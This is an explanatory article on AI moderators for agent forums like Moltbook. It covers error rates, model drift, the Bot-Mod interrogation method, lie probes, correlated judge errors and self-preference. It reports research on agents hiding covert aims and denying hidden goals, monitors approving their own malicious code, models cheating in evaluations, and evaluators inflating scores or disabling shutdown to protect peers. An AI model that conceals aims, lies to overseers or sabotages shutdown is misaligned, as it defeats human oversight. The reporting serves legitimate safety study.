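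The researchers then had a judge compare pairs of investigations and made half of the training cases harmless. The resulting auditor, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 99.6 on their measure of avoiding false positives and slightly above the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on overall audit quality. These were staged investigations rather than forum posts, so the score doesn't carry over to a forum. But the failed attempts show how a platform could make its own moderator unreliable, because a system rewarded only for finding problems will tend to report them even where there are none.

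### Different answers to the same post

All these calculations assume that a moderator's error rates stay constant. But platforms usually rent their models from companies that update them, so a moderator that passed its tests in March may have different error rates by June.

Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026), in *Toward Agentic Governance*, studied how much such changes affect what an agent does on a forum. They gave different models samples from about 71,000 pairs of posts and critical replies from Reddit and Moltbook, and measured how often each model declined to answer the critic. Their percentages show whether the same input keeps producing the same decision, but they aren't moderation error rates, because deciding whether to reply is different from deciding whether to remove a post.

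The paper's most prominent example concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent. Its default setting, "opus", refers to the current version of the Opus model, so the version can change without the user doing anything. On Reddit's r/buildapc, a forum about assembling computers, the agent declined to answer 32% of challenges under the default setting, compared with 7% when the researchers fixed the version at Opus 4.7. The paper attributes this 25-point gap to a silent change of version.

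The paper's breakdown contradicts this, attributing only about 2.5 of the 25 points to the model version, 12.5 to the software around the model and 10 to the default system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's text. The 32% also comes from just 40 cases, with a margin of error of 15 points either way. On Moltbook, the gap was close to zero.

A comparison of two OpenAI models gives cleaner evidence because the researchers called them directly rather than through an agent's software. Across nine communities, GPT-5.5 declined 27.9 percentage points more often than GPT-5.4. The difference was 50.3 points on r/Showerthoughts and 3.3 on r/buildapc.

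In that comparison, the researchers asked the models what the original poster would be likely to write back, so the models were partly predicting human behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers told each model that it was the author and could choose not to respond. GPT-5.4 declined 3.9% of visible challenges and GPT-5.5 declined 6.8%. The same update had a large effect with one wording and a small effect with the other, a difference that is hard to predict without testing both wordings.

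Switching to another company's model can have a larger effect. With no policy in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 51.5% of challenges, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B declined almost none. The Llama and Qwen models are far smaller, so size may explain as much of the difference as the company does. The forum's name also mattered. Given the same posts, Claude declined 42.7% of challenges when the prompt placed them in a Moltbook community about AI and 97.7% when it placed them on r/Showerthoughts.

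Claude Opus 4.8 did the auditing in Hall and Thompson's study, but Claude Opus 5 refused when given the same prompt. A platform that had upgraded without testing would have lost its working auditor.

A platform can protect itself by keeping the model version, prompt and surrounding software fixed, and by rerunning a set of posts with known answers before changing any of them. Zhang, Chu and Krishnan recommend recording these settings with every audit, along with the program that turns the model's text into a verdict. Otherwise, an operator who later asks why a post was removed may be querying a changed system that would have left it up.

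### When the rules become a prompt

The easiest way to set up an AI moderator is to paste the community's written rules into a prompt and ask a model to apply them. Companies now sell or release models for this purpose. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for instance, takes a developer's written policy, reasons about it and returns a decision with an explanation. The developer can then change a rule by editing the policy instead of training a new model.

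How well this works seems to depend on how much judgment the rule requires. When Zhang, Chu and Krishnan told models to decline every challenge, six models did so in 93.5% to 100% of cases. In another prompt, they told the models to answer substantive points but allowed them to decline challenges that were "bad-faith, off-topic, or dismissable". Claude then declined 66.5% of challenges, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B declined 40.9%, and Llama declined none.

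Llama didn't strictly disobey, since the rule allowed it to decline but didn't require it to. The researchers had also fitted the text to Claude's behaviour. But most community rules resemble the second prompt more than the first. Rules like "no spam" and "be civil" are short because moderators already share an idea of what they mean.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of moderation happens outside the text of the rules. Moderators discuss difficult cases, and members' appeals sometimes show that a rule is badly written. Words also mean different things in different communities, and volunteers who belong to a community know its usage. A model given only the finished rules has no access to these discussions, appeals or local knowledge.

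Moltbook has a rule against promoting cryptocurrency on the main board, but an agent might quote a line of token-minting code to complain about it. Human moderators would probably argue about the first such post, agree that complaints are allowed, and remember the decision. A model with the rule in its prompt decides the question afresh each time, and may decide it differently, until somebody notices and adds an exception.

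Neumann and colleagues also expect people to reword the rules until the model applies them as intended. The community will then have rules that suit that model, and may need new ones when the model changes. Some moderators may keep the working prompt secret to make evasion harder, which would prevent members from reading the rules that actually apply to them. Volunteers who stop judging cases gradually lose the knowledge they need to correct the model.

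A platform's prompt doesn't always determine what a model does either. Models give instructions from the company that developed them priority over those from the business that rents them. The refusals by Fable 5 and Opus 5 may be an example, since METR prompted them for a label and something in their training apparently took priority.

The paper makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment. It compares AI moderation with human moderation at its best, but volunteers are also inconsistent, and many communities never discuss their difficult cases. A platform can recover some of what AI moderation loses by putting past decisions into the prompt along with the rules. Accountability is harder to add, and Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions because a model can't be held accountable for a ban.

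### Counting misconduct and catching it

The acceptable error rate depends on how a platform uses the auditor. Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors aren't good enough when a platform must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

Errors do less damage to an estimate because it is possible to correct for them. If *q* is the share of posts that a moderator flags, the true base rate is

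*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

The moderator in the example flagged 5.75% of all posts. Subtracting the 5% false positive rate leaves 0.75%, and dividing that by 0.75 gives 1%, the correct share of harmful posts. The platform still doesn't know which flags are false.

This only works if the platform knows the moderator's error rates accurately. If the false positive rate were 4.5%, the same flags would imply a base rate of 1.7%, and at 5.5% they would imply 0.3%. A version change can therefore ruin the estimate too. If an update raises the false positive rate from 5% to 6% and nobody notices, the number of flags rises from 5,750 to 6,740, and the estimated share of harmful posts more than doubles, to 2.3%, although nothing on the forum has changed.

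A false positive rate of about 6% would also be enough to explain why Zerhoudi and colleagues found so much more malicious content on Moltbook than 10a Labs did.

Checking a random sample of flags by hand is safer than relying on an old error rate. If reviewers examined 500 of the 5,750 flags, they would find about 70 correct ones, and the platform could estimate that it had caught roughly 630 to 970 harmful posts. Estimating how many it had missed is harder, because the 200 missed posts are scattered among the 94,250 that the moderator passed, and a sample of 1,000 would contain about two.

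*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to search logs of hacking exercises for actions that broke the rules. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false positives and tested it on cases of cheating that people had identified. Every model the institute evaluated had tried to cheat at least some of the time.

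AISI treats its percentages as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. That is reasonable only if the missed cases outnumber the remaining false positives. For published capability results, AISI staff also review the logs by hand, because one undetected cheat could make a model look more capable than it is.

Forum moderators also need to know both how common harmful posts are and which posts are harmful. An estimate that 1% of posts are harmful, with a small margin of error, is enough to decide whether a new posting limit is working. But moderators can't use it to justify banning a particular agent or to find the one post that is sending other agents' passwords to a stranger.

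## Can questioning an agent reveal a hidden aim?

An agent on Moltbook's coding board asks how other agents have configured the software that tests and releases their code, including their environment variables. Its operator may need a working setup to copy. But environment variables often contain passwords and access keys, so a thief could post the same question. If the two posts are identical, a moderator that reads only the text has to allow both or remove both.

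Advice raises the same problem. Two agents may recommend the same cryptocurrency exchange, one because its operator has had good results there and the other because its operator owns the exchange. The difference is in the operators' instructions, which the platform can't see. Earlier posts may help the platform tell the two agents apart, unless the accounts are new.

A platform can also question an agent before deciding whether to allow its post or comment. *Moltbook Moderation* (Al-Lawati, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) describes Bot-Mod, a moderator that does this. An ordinary content filter first removes obvious spam and abuse. Bot-Mod then works only from the text and the agent's answers, without access to the agent's instructions or underlying model.

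### How Bot-Mod works

Bot-Mod assumes that every author has one of five intents. Only organic contribution counts as benign.

| Intent | What the agent is doing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organic contribution | Sharing knowledge or joining the discussion | Explaining how to set up OpenClaw |
| Elicitation | Extracting sensitive information from other agents | Asking for environment variables |
| Narrative pushing | Shifting beliefs for its own benefit | Arguing, along with other accounts, for one crypto exchange |
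| Subtle promotion | Advertising while posing as an ordinary member | Presenting its own exchange as the new trend |
| Spam | Flooding a board or posting off topic | Asking a coding question on a politics board |

To make this list, the researchers collected candidate intents from earlier work on online behaviour and had GPT-5-mini label a sample of Moltbook posts. Human annotators then merged the labels and dropped those with little support on the site.

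The moderator first estimates how likely each intent is from the text and the community it appeared in. It then opens a conversation with the agent, says that a moderator is reviewing it, and shows the agent what it posted. The agent keeps its operator's instructions throughout, so a hidden aim can still influence its answers. The moderator asks up to three questions drawn from investigative interviewing, the methods investigators use to get accounts from suspects and witnesses.

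To assess an agent's answers, Bot-Mod has the moderator model take on each of the five roles in turn. In the promotion role, the model is told to steer people toward a product it benefits from while sounding neutral, and in the organic role, it is told to take part in the discussion with nothing to hide. Under each role, the model calculates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the agent's actual answer. If the answer is more likely to come from a hidden promoter than from an honest member, Bot-Mod raises its estimated probability that the agent is secretly promoting something.

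Let *P*(*h*) be the current probability of intent *h*, *s*(*h*) the average log-probability per token of the answer under that intent, and *w* a fixed weight. The new probability is

*P*′(*h*) = *P*(*h*) · exp(*w* · *s*(*h*)) / Σ *P*(*k*) · exp(*w* · *s*(*k*)),

where the sum runs over all the intents *k*, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a post praises an exchange, and the only plausible intents are promotion and organic contribution. From the post alone, the moderator gives promotion a probability of 0.4, or odds of 0.67. The moderator then asks a question, and the answer scores 0.05 per token higher under promotion. With a weight of 15.4, this multiplies the odds of promotion by exp(15.4 × 0.05), or about 2.16. The odds rise to 1.44, a probability of about 0.59. Two more answers with the same advantage would raise the probability to 0.76 and then 0.87.

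The weight makes the moderator much more cautious than a textbook calculation, which would count every token in full. An advantage of 0.05 means that each token is about 5% more probable under promotion. In the textbook calculation, a 150-token answer with that advantage would raise the odds about 1,800-fold and settle the case by itself. That would put far too much trust in the moderator's idea of how a promoter talks. The researchers fitted the weight to their training data and got 15.4, so an answer of any length counts for about as much as 15 tokens would in the textbook calculation.

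Questioning ends when the estimate converges, or after the third answer at the latest. The moderator then flags the agent if the probability of the malicious intents is high enough.

Bot-Mod needs the probability that its moderator model assigns to text the model didn't write. A platform can get this by running an open model on its own servers, but companies that sell access to models often don't provide it.

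### What the questions add

Al-Lawati and colleagues tested Bot-Mod on synthetic agents. GPT-5 wrote each agent's instructions, which gave the agent one of the five intents and a role suited to a real Moltbook community, and a second model checked that the instructions matched the intent. The agents then wrote posts, or comments on real Moltbook posts. They ran on Qwen3, Mistral and Llama 3.1, three small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The moderator also ran on Qwen3. Some test items came from communities in the training data, and others from new communities.

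The main score is a composite of two F1 scores, one for separating malicious agents from benign ones and one for naming the type of malicious intent:

composite = (F1 for malicious or benign)^0.7 × (F1 for type)^0.3.

Bot-Mod scored 0.736 on familiar communities and 0.684 on new ones. Its first estimates, made before it asked any questions, scored 0.610 and 0.604. The researchers also compared it with other methods, including the four below. In the single-prompt method, a model reads the text once and names the intent. In the self-criticism method, the model then critiques and revises that label. BERT is an older and much smaller language model that the researchers trained on their own examples. AgentXposed is another interrogation method.

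| Method | Recall, familiar | False positive rate, familiar | Recall, new | False positive rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-Mod | 67% | 9.1% | 58% | 7.0% |
| Single prompt | 50% | 5.5% | 54% | 9.2% |
| Self-criticism | 50% | 18.5% | 53% | 21.2% |
| BERT | 55% | 9.6% | 42% | 8.9% |
| AgentXposed | 47% | 23.9% | 48% | 25.4% |

Bot-Mod caught more malicious agents than the single prompt on familiar communities, but it also flagged more honest ones. To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers adjusted Bot-Mod's threshold until both had the same false positive rate. Bot-Mod then caught 60% of malicious agents on familiar communities, while the single prompt caught 50%. On new communities, the figures were 66% and 54%. Questioning therefore helps detect malicious agents, though Bot-Mod still missed 40% of them on familiar communities and 34% on new ones.

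Questioning seems to help most where there is little text to judge. In an earlier version of Bot-Mod, the moderator model voted on the intent after each answer instead of scoring probabilities. That version beat the single prompt by about 0.06 on posts and 0.11 on comments, averaged over the three agent models on familiar communities. Comments are usually shorter, so the first estimate is based on less text.

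A far larger share of Bot-Mod's flags would be false on a real forum, where malicious items are likely to be rarer than in this test. The test's recall and precision figures imply that about 43% of the items from familiar communities were malicious. At the 1.48% rate that 10a Labs found on Moltbook, only about 10% of the flags would be correct. At the company's broader rate of 18.28%, about 62% would be. Neither rate measures how many agents have hidden aims, since 10a Labs also judged posts by their text.

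The composite score can hide this problem. With Mistral as the moderator instead of Qwen3, the composite was slightly higher, at 0.738 on familiar communities and 0.712 on new ones. But Mistral wrongly flagged 35% of honest agents on familiar communities and 40% on new ones. With Llama as the moderator, the rates were 27% and 24%. Because nearly half of the test agents were malicious, a moderator could flag many honest ones and still get a good F1 score.

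### Reading answers and scoring them

The answers also help moderators that don't use Bot-Mod's scoring, but they lead those moderators to wrongly flag more honest agents. Al-Lawati and colleagues gave the other prompting methods the same three questions and answers. On familiar communities, the single prompt's composite score rose from 0.601 to 0.665, but its false positive rate also rose, from 5.5% to 15.8%. The self-criticism method flagged 69% of honest agents after reading their answers, up from 18.5%.

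One possible reason is that an interrogation transcript looks incriminating. An honest agent explaining its motives to a moderator may sound defensive, and a model that is then asked to criticise its own first verdict can easily find grounds for suspicion. Bot-Mod's scoring reduces this risk by comparing each answer with what an honest agent would say to the same question.

The researchers also tested an AI judge that read Bot-Mod's questions and answers and named the most likely intent. It scored 0.655 on familiar communities and 0.661 on new ones. The judge's gain over estimates made without questions was about a third of Bot-Mod's gain on familiar communities and about 70% of it on new ones. Part of the advantage of Bot-Mod's scoring may therefore come from constants that the researchers fitted on familiar communities.

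*Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentXposed, a method for teams of agents that looks for changes in an agent's apparent personality. A model rates the agent from 1 to 10 on the six traits of HEXACO, a psychological framework that includes honesty and humility. The model then asks questions based on the Reid technique, a method for interrogating criminal suspects, and rates the agent again after each answer. If the ratings move by more than one point on average, AgentXposed flags the agent.

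In their own tests of AgentXposed, Xie and colleagues planted a saboteur in a team of agents answering exam questions. Some saboteurs worked covertly, for example by arguing for plausible but inferior answers or slowing the team down with needless checks. AgentXposed detected these saboteurs with F1 scores of about 0.65 to 0.81, and did better when the saboteur was openly hostile or stated false facts.

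AgentXposed did poorly against Bot-Mod partly because the setting changed. In a team, it can compare an agent's answers with the agent's role and earlier messages, but in the Bot-Mod test it had only one post or comment to compare them with. An agent that keeps up the same pretence in its post and its answers shows no change, and an honest agent's tone may change just because a moderator is questioning it.

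### Agents that conceal their aims

Al-Lawati and colleagues also told malicious agents to appear innocent under questioning. The AI judge's recall fell by 11 to 13 percentage points, while recall with likelihood scoring did not fall. This may be because the malicious roles that Bot-Mod uses for scoring already include concealment, such as promoting a product while never appearing promotional. An agent told to seem innocent therefore still roughly matches a malicious role. The judge has to take the agent's answers at face value, and the instruction makes them sound more innocent.

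The earlier, voting version of Bot-Mod gave more mixed results. Its test added one sentence instructing the agents to switch to benign behaviour if the moderator interrogated them. For posts, the moderator separated malicious from benign at least as well as before, perhaps because a flat denial contradicted the advertising in the post. Comments contain less evidence for a denial to contradict, and for agents running on Qwen3 in familiar communities, the composite score on malicious comments fell from 0.640 to 0.585.

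A single sentence is a weak form of concealment, and operators who know how the moderator works could prepare their agents more thoroughly. Under the update formula, if an answer is equally probable under promotion and organic contribution, *s*(*h*) is the same for both and their odds don't change. No amount of questioning would therefore change the moderator's estimate of an agent that perfectly imitated an honest one.

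In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two specially trained models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One of them was lying, but nobody could tell which from the denials alone.

The researchers could often tell false denials from true ones using a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. With the models' written reasoning removed, the probe detected 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones. Results for other goals varied. For a model trained to underperform in mathematics, the probe scored a lie higher than an honest denial only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

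A forum's moderator can't probe an agent's model, because the model runs on the operator's machine or on the servers of the company that developed it. That company could run a probe, but the forum would see the results only if the company agreed to share them.

Even a probe depends on questioning the model in the right setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but to behave normally with customers on the free tier. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials when it was talking with business customers but only 2% when it was talking with free-tier customers, possibly because the model didn't "believe" it had the goal in that setting. Bot-Mod reduces this risk by questioning the agent with its operator's instructions in place and showing it the suspicious post.

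### Would it work on larger models?

The agents in the Bot-Mod test were much smaller than the commercial models behind many agents on Moltbook. Larger models can hide an aim when told to. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary job and a hidden one, such as organising a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside address. They told the model to keep the hidden job confidential. When they asked it directly whether it had a hidden objective, it never admitted to one, for an F1 score of 0.

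The researchers then trained the same model on 770 short exchanges in which it answered factual questions, sometimes wrongly, and truthfully said whether its answer had been correct. None of these exchanges involved hidden objectives. Yet when the trained model was questioned about its own hidden objectives, its answers identified them with an F1 score of 0.98, and it still carried them out as successfully as before. A forum can't retrain its members, but a model's developer could use such training to make agents easier to question.

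Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed more without any special training, up to 40% of the details of its hidden objectives. When Li and colleagues wrote the opening words of a confession for it, it disclosed all the details. But when its instructions also contained an innocent cover story, it mentioned that story in at least 97% of trials. A forum moderator can't write the start of another agent's answer, and the agent's operator can easily add a cover story to its instructions.

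These results make it hard to predict how well Bot-Mod would work against larger agents. Some may answer more honestly, while others may imitate an honest member more convincingly. Even among the small models in the earlier Bot-Mod test, Qwen3 hid its aims better than Mistral or Llama.

Whether questioning works also depends on how an agent acquired its aim. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to have hidden behaviours and deny them. Three of the detectors, which use a model's internal activity or output probabilities, had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. Balanced accuracy is the average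 of the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

The fourth detector, a model that reads the private reasoning behind an answer, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. Cooney and colleagues warn that this score is partly an artefact, because they selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Bot-Mod doesn't see such reasoning, and it scores answers differently from all four detectors, so these figures don't predict its error rate. But they show that a method can work well on aims set by a prompt and fail on aims set by training.

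On a forum like Moltbook, hidden aims probably come from prompts more often than from training. An operator can give an OpenClaw agent a secret sales job by editing a text file, whereas training a model takes more effort and skill. The Bot-Mod test therefore resembles the usual threat in this respect, but it provides little evidence about an operator who trains a model for the purpose.

### Questioning agents on a live forum

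The agents in the experiment had to answer, but most posters on Moltbook never return to their threads. A moderator that posted its questions there as comments would get no reply to most of them. It couldn't treat a missing reply as evidence of guilt, because honest agents are just as likely to be absent.

Moltbook's posting puzzle suggests sending the questions as soon as an agent submits a post, while the agent is still active, and hiding the post until the answers arrive. If the site instead asked questions only during the agent's scheduled visits, three questions could take an hour and a half, and the site would have to either delay an honest post or leave a harmful one up in the meantime.

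Bot-Mod also needs about 18 model calls per item because it scores every answer under five roles. Moltbook received about 17,600 posts a day in early March and averaged about 167,000 comments a day over the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied. Questioning the agent behind every post and comment would take about 3.3 million calls a day. Covering only posts would take about 317,000, but would leave out comments, where the questions seem to help most.

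Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest that a platform could make fewer model calls by questioning only agents flagged by a content classifier that takes little compute. But the posts that most need questioning are those the classifier would rate as harmless. A platform could instead select posts that could benefit the agent, such as recommendations from new accounts or requests for configuration details. The researchers acknowledge that attackers could still flood the forum with borderline posts to use up the moderator's computing budget. They also didn't test posts containing prompt injections aimed at the moderator.

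The fixed list of intents can cause Bot-Mod to miss hidden aims and to flag honest agents. An agent with an aim that isn't on the list, such as collecting upvotes to sell the account later, gets whichever label fits best, which may be organic contribution. A company's support agent that openly recommends the company's product has a commercial aim but hides nothing, and Bot-Mod's only roles for it are organic member and covert advertiser. A platform could add an intent for declared advertising, but it would need examples of such agents to refit the weight and recheck the false positive rate.

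## Do AI moderators share blind spots with the agents they judge?

In the Bot-Mod tests, the moderator and some of the agents it questioned ran on Qwen3. On Moltbook, most agents that disclose their model say it is Claude. If a platform like this chose Claude as its moderator, the moderator would often be judging agents that run on the same model.

A moderator and an agent that are copies of the same model may make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data. The moderator may also rate a post more favourably because the post resembles its own writing, or treat another agent leniently because it sides with that agent. The evidence is strongest for shared mistakes, which also occur between models from different developers.

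### Models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree on a third of the questions that both got wrong. On average, pairs of models agreed on 60% of them. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs agreed on 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

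Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But agreement was higher between models from the same developer and, on the second leaderboard, between models with the same architecture. It was also higher when both models were more accurate, even if they came from different developers.

A judge without an answer key has to compare each answer with its own, so if it makes the same mistake as the model it is judging, it marks the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues tested this by using the answers of each developer's best model as the key for all the other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of less accurate models, especially those from its own developer. It also underestimated more accurate ones, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

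Measuring how similar two models are is harder than it looks. Accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

CAPA = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ),

where *c*ₒ is how often the two models agree and *c*ₑ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If the accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂ and each question has *k* options, then

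*c*ₑ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1).

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its top answer.

Suppose two models agree on 90% of four-option questions. If each is right half the time, independent models would agree on 33%, so CAPA is 0.85. If each is right 90% of the time, independent models would agree on 81%, so CAPA is 0.46.

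Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to exam questions, again without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Much of that correlation arose because accurate models resemble good judges. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

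They also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. If that trend has continued, platforms that upgrade their moderators will see fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will be ones that other good models also make.

A moderator only has to decide whether a post is harmful, so the relevant quantity is how often two models misjudge the same posts. The usual measure is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both models always fail on the same posts.

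*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of nine models from seven developers overlap. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one.

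Newer models' errors overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. On a general data set, the models were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On a safety data set, they were right only 71% of the time, and the correlation was 0.60.

These figures may be too high, because a wrong reference label can make correct judges appear to share a mistake. Suppose two judges independently make mistakes on 4% of items, and another 4% of items are mislabelled. Both judges will usually appear wrong on the mislabelled items, which alone produces a correlation of about 0.46 between their errors. Hossain and colleagues flipped some labels at random and found that their estimate hardly changed, but they tested ten judges built on small open models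 that were wrong on more than a third of the items. A few wrong labels affect the estimate much more when judges are wrong on only 8%.

Kohli's reference answers are more dependable, at least for the pairs on which 80 or more of the 100 people agreed. The results for those pairs imply a correlation of about 0.30. A correlation of 0.3 to 0.6 therefore seems reasonable for capable models, although none of these studies measured how often moderators miss the same harmful posts by agents.

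### What shared mistakes cost

Platforms often add a second moderator to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each of two moderators misses a share *q* of harmful posts. If their errors were independent, both would miss *q*² of them. The correlation *r* between their misses is, by definition,

*r* = (*P* − *q*²) / (*q*(1 − *q*)),

where *P* is the share of harmful posts that both miss. Rearranging gives

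*P* = *q*² + *rq*(1 − *q*).

With *q* at 10%, the results are as follows.

| Error correlation | Both moderators miss | Share of the first moderator's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the pair misses more than six times as many harmful posts as a platform would expect if it assumed their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that their three leading models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The formula gives 7.4, close to that measurement, for an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56.

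Correlation also makes a second moderator less useful for removing false flags. In the earlier example of a forum with 100,000 posts, an independent second check would raise precision from 14% to 72%. If the two moderators' errors had a correlation of 0.6, for both misses and false flags, the second check would keep 736 of the 800 true flags and about 3,070 of the 4,950 false ones, raising precision to just 19%.

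The same arithmetic applies to an agent and its moderator. Suppose an honest agent recognises 90% of scams and passes the other 10% on to its followers as useful tips. The moderator also recognises 90% of all scams. But the scams in this agent's posts are the ones that fooled the agent, and if the two systems' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the moderator catches only 36% of those. A platform that had tested its moderator on a random sample of scams would have expected it to catch 90%.

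An agent whose operator wrote the scam is different, because the scam didn't have to fool that agent. But the moderator still shares blind spots with the agents that read the post, so a scam that gets past the moderator is more likely than the average scam to fool them too.

### Models that judge their own work

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to self-preference, a tendency to favour that text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that traced the preference to familiarity. Models give higher scores to text whose wording is predictable to them, and a model's own text is always fairly predictable to it. This would also explain why some judges favour related models.

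A judge that prefers answers from its own model family may be right, if those answers are better. *Great Models Think Alike* accounts for this possibility by controlling for accuracy, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites other work that used tasks with checkable answers.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI judges favour other models from their own family as well as themselves. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text, and all of them favoured their own output. Within the Qwen family, nine of the twelve comparisons between different models showed a preference for the related model. Coin flips would produce nine or more about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, is closer to moderation because its judges decide whether a response is acceptable. Some of the judges came from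 the same families as the models being tested, and these judges showed no strong tendency to pass their own family's responses.

Khullar and colleagues studied a related problem, in which the text stays the same and only its apparent author changes. Ten models wrote code or took actions such as reading and sending email, then rated how correct or risky their work was. In the baseline, the model saw the work in a new conversation, as material supplied by a user. In the other versions, it rated the work in the same response that produced it, or in its next turn.

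When monitors rated code in a new conversation, they scored working code above broken code 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when a model rated its own code in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it did so in the same response. Ratings rose most for broken code, where leniency does the most harm. In another test, a monitor was five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction when it had written the code itself. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action.

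Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the effect, and being told who wrote the code didn't cause it. When the researchers showed the code in a new conversation and said the model had written it, the average rating usually moved by less than half a point out of 10. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), which tested ten newer models, concludes that such labels do matter. A platform doesn't have to settle this disagreement if it removes the model's name from whatever it sends to the moderator.

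A forum moderator normally reads each post in a new conversation, so it avoids most of this bias even if it runs on the same model as the author. The risk is greater for an agent that checks its own post before publishing it, an inexpensive safeguard that many operators might choose. Operators could easily overlook the problem, because testing a self-check on other agents' posts would make it look more reliable than it is. In the coding test, a monitor scored 99% when rating another model's code, even when the prompt presented that code as the monitor's own.

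### Models that protect other models

A model might also recognise misconduct and choose not to report it. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers at two University of California campuses asked one AI agent to evaluate another, which would be shut down if it scored poorly. Nobody told the evaluators to prevent the shutdown, but all seven models did so in some trials. Some inflated the other agent's scores or disabled the shutdown mechanism. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly, arguing that the other agent deserved an appeals process.

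An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, gives more detail on the design. In one task, the evaluator scored 20 of the other agent's outputs against a benchmark, and the experimenters had chosen outputs bad enough to fail. The evaluator could also read a record of how well the two agents had worked together. The replication covered five of the models and found that, in most scenarios, evaluators again favoured the other agent, especially after a good working relationship. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

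The replication also tested whether models would protect a person. When the evaluator's low score would get a human employee fired instead, four models inflated scores and broke rules about as often as they had for an agent. The samples were small, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the simplest explanation is that models are reluctant to cause serious harm to any colleague, rather than loyal to other AI systems in particular. Safety training may have taught them to avoid harm in general.

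That is only partly reassuring for a platform, because a moderator that hesitates to punish anyone will let off guilty agents even if it has no special sympathy for AI. Moderating a forum also differs from these experiments, since deleting a post is much less drastic than a shutdown and the moderator has had no earlier contact with most of the agents. A permanent ban is closer to what the experiments tested, particularly if the moderator has dealt with the agent for months.

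Platforms could reduce this risk by separating the verdict from the penalty. The moderator would decide only whether a post broke a rule, and ordinary software would apply the penalty without telling the moderator what it was. Platforms could also help by withholding records of friendly dealings between the moderator and the agent, such as the agent thanking it for help, because the moderator doesn't need them to judge a post. The moderator may still need the account's past posts to interpret an ambiguous one.

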